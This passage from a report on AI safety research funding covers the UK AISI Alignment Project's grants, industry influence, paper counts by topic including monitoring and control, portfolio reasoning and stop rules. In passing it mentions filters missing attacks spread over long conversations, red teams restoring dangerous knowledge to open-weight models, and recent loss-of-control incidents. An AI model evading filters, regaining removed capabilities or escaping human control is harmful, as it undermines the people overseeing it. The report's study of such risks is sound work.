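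*UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes a way to find specific projects. The team sketches a safety case for a future AI system, looks for steps that nobody can yet support, and turns those gaps into research problems. This ties each project to a future decision, such as whether to release a model. The method can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to include in the sketch.

### Where funders put their money

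The Alignment Project pays for research on AI systems that might act harmfully by themselves, so it covers little of the misuse problem. In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the project's total funding had reached £27 million. Its 60 projects are in fields ranging from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, and individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

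UK AISI assessed the applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Feasibility resembles tractability, and actionability probably covers part of the chance of adoption. The criteria don't include whether the research would have happened without the grant. For its separate Challenge Fund, AISI did want proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but applicants have an obvious reason to say that their research meets this condition.

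AISI could check whether the research it funds would have happened without its money by following up the applicants it turned down. It shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, which leaves 41 that came close. If half of those 41 teams did the research with other money, perhaps half of the funded teams would have too. The share among funded teams might be higher, since they had stronger proposals and could probably have found other backers more easily.

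OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, or about 21%, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Companies might steer public research towards problems they would have paid to solve anyway, or away from questions that could embarrass them. For example, O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have an incentive to understate what its models can do. But companies also know which methods would work in their products, and they are more likely to adopt research they helped to choose.

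Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and there is no evidence that OpenAI influenced the choice. But a company can also influence a programme earlier, when someone decides what it will cover. A funder that takes money from companies could reduce this risk by letting people without ties to them set the scope, and by reserving some of the money for work the companies might dislike, such as independent studies of how often their safeguards fail.

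Other large funders have different priorities. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares AI development to alchemy and calls for research that would give it a scientific basis. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of technical safety in 2025. Its staff also mentor participants in the research training programme MATS. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, the participants' tasks include assessing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grants. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* describes a 2026 call for work on preventing and responding to engineered biological threats, partly because AI could make them easier to develop. This work can reduce harm from AI misuse even if every chatbot's safeguards fail.

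Plans like these can change quickly. AISI expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. A researcher who avoided alignment because they expected a large fund to cover it soon would have misjudged how neglected it was.

### Counting papers to find neglected areas

Spending figures are often secret, so people also look for neglected areas by counting papers. Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019, and 8.3% of those accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026. These figures come from a language model that read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 accepted papers and labelled 2,328 as AI safety research.

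The share grew about 25-fold, although the starting share is a rough estimate based on nine papers. The number of safety papers rose from 370 in 2024 to 999 in 2026, even without the third conference, so a two-year-old estimate of neglectedness is probably out of date. If spending on open-weight safeguards had grown as fast as these papers, from £5 million to £13.5 million, the gain from an extra £1 million in the worked example would have fallen from 0.064 to about 0.024.

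The papers are spread very unevenly over topics:

| Topic | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Control | 9 |
| Biological risk | 3 |

The 200-fold difference in paper counts is an unreliable measure of how much more neglected biological risk is than interpretability. Biologists rarely publish at machine learning conferences, and some of their work on misuse is too sensitive to publish anywhere. The count also leaves out reports, blog posts and unpublished company research, which matters for monitoring and control because companies do much of that work on their own systems. Each paper got only one label, so a paper on monitoring for biological misuse may not be counted under biological risk.

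The number of papers in an area is a poor guide to how much is spent on it. A student can test a jailbreak for a few hundred pounds, while training a model from scratch on filtered data may cost millions. Even an accurate spending figure would show only how crowded an area is. A funder would still need to know how much harm the area addresses and whether more work would help.

The count is most useful for prompting questions. Only nine conference papers on control appeared in eight years, so a funder should find out whether researchers publish elsewhere, whether conferences reject their work, or whether hardly anyone works on control. A few phone calls to people in the field would probably be enough to find out.

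### How widely to spread the money

Diminishing returns, a common argument for funding several directions at once, matter only to a large funder in the worked example. If each 1% increase in spending solves the same amount of the problem, open-weight safeguards remain the better choice until spending on them reaches about £18 million a year. A funder with £10 million should spend all of it on these safeguards if it trusts the numbers.

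A portfolio of research directions makes sense because we shouldn't put much trust in our estimates of which ones will work. Suppose three approaches to the same problem each have a 30% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they succeed or fail together because they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it is still 30%. For example, three filters that each check one message at a time may all miss an attack spread over a long conversation. A filter, a system that monitors accounts and a programme that checks orders for DNA would be less likely to fail together.

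A portfolio also helps with disagreements about values. If someone assigns a large enough harm to a future catastrophe, research on it will outrank research on any present misuse, however unlikely it is to help. A funder can avoid this by first splitting its money, for instance half for current misuse and half for harms from later systems. It can then use the formula within each half, where the evidence is more alike. The split is still a value judgement, so the funder should publish and explain it.

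If a funder splits £1 million into ten equal grants, each may be too small to produce a useful result, especially if the research involves training models. A small funder could instead fully fund one project and leave the rest of the portfolio to other funders, provided it knows what they are funding.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A funder can afford to try more ideas if it stops failing projects early. Suppose each project costs £1 million and one in four will succeed. A funder with £10 million that pays for every project in full can support ten projects and expect 2.5 successes.

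If the funder can recognise failures and stop them after spending £250,000, the average project costs 0.25 × £1 million + 0.75 × £250,000, or about £440,000. The same £10 million then pays for about 23 projects, with 5.7 expected successes. Even if the funder wrongly stopped a fifth of the projects that would have worked, it could expect five successes, twice as many as if it stopped none early. It would need enough good proposals, but AISI's 41 rejected finalists suggest that these exist.

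The funder should write the rule before the work begins. Researchers who have spent a year on a method can usually find a reason to continue, and Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders before deciding that it had been measuring the wrong thing. For the directions discussed here, the rules might look like this:

| Research | Continue after a year if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
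| Filters for closed models | The new filter stops more unfamiliar attacks than the current one, with no more false refusals | A company has started to pay for the same work |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | They withstand ten times as much retraining as the best published method | A red team can cheaply restore the dangerous knowledge |
| Theory about later systems | It has produced a prediction that other researchers can test | The prediction fails, or nobody can say what would count against the theory |
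| A measurement study | A funder or developer has agreed to act on the result | Everyone would make the same decision whatever the result |

Theoretical work might reasonably get more than a year, but its researchers should still name a result they expect and a date they expect it by, so that the funder can tell slow progress from no progress.

Someone with no stake in the project also needs to enforce the rule. The researchers know the work best but have the most to lose, and the staff member who chose the grant may not want to admit a mistake. A funder could ask an outside reviewer to check the result against the written rule, and offer the researchers a few months' pay to publish what went wrong. Other teams would then be less likely to repeat the failure.

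Funders also need to revise their rankings when events make them outdated. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which presents a 2026 survey of national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the recent loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed. The IAPS survey closed more than a year earlier. A funder that still relies on either survey could ask a few of the same experts which answers they would now change, and move uncommitted money accordingly.
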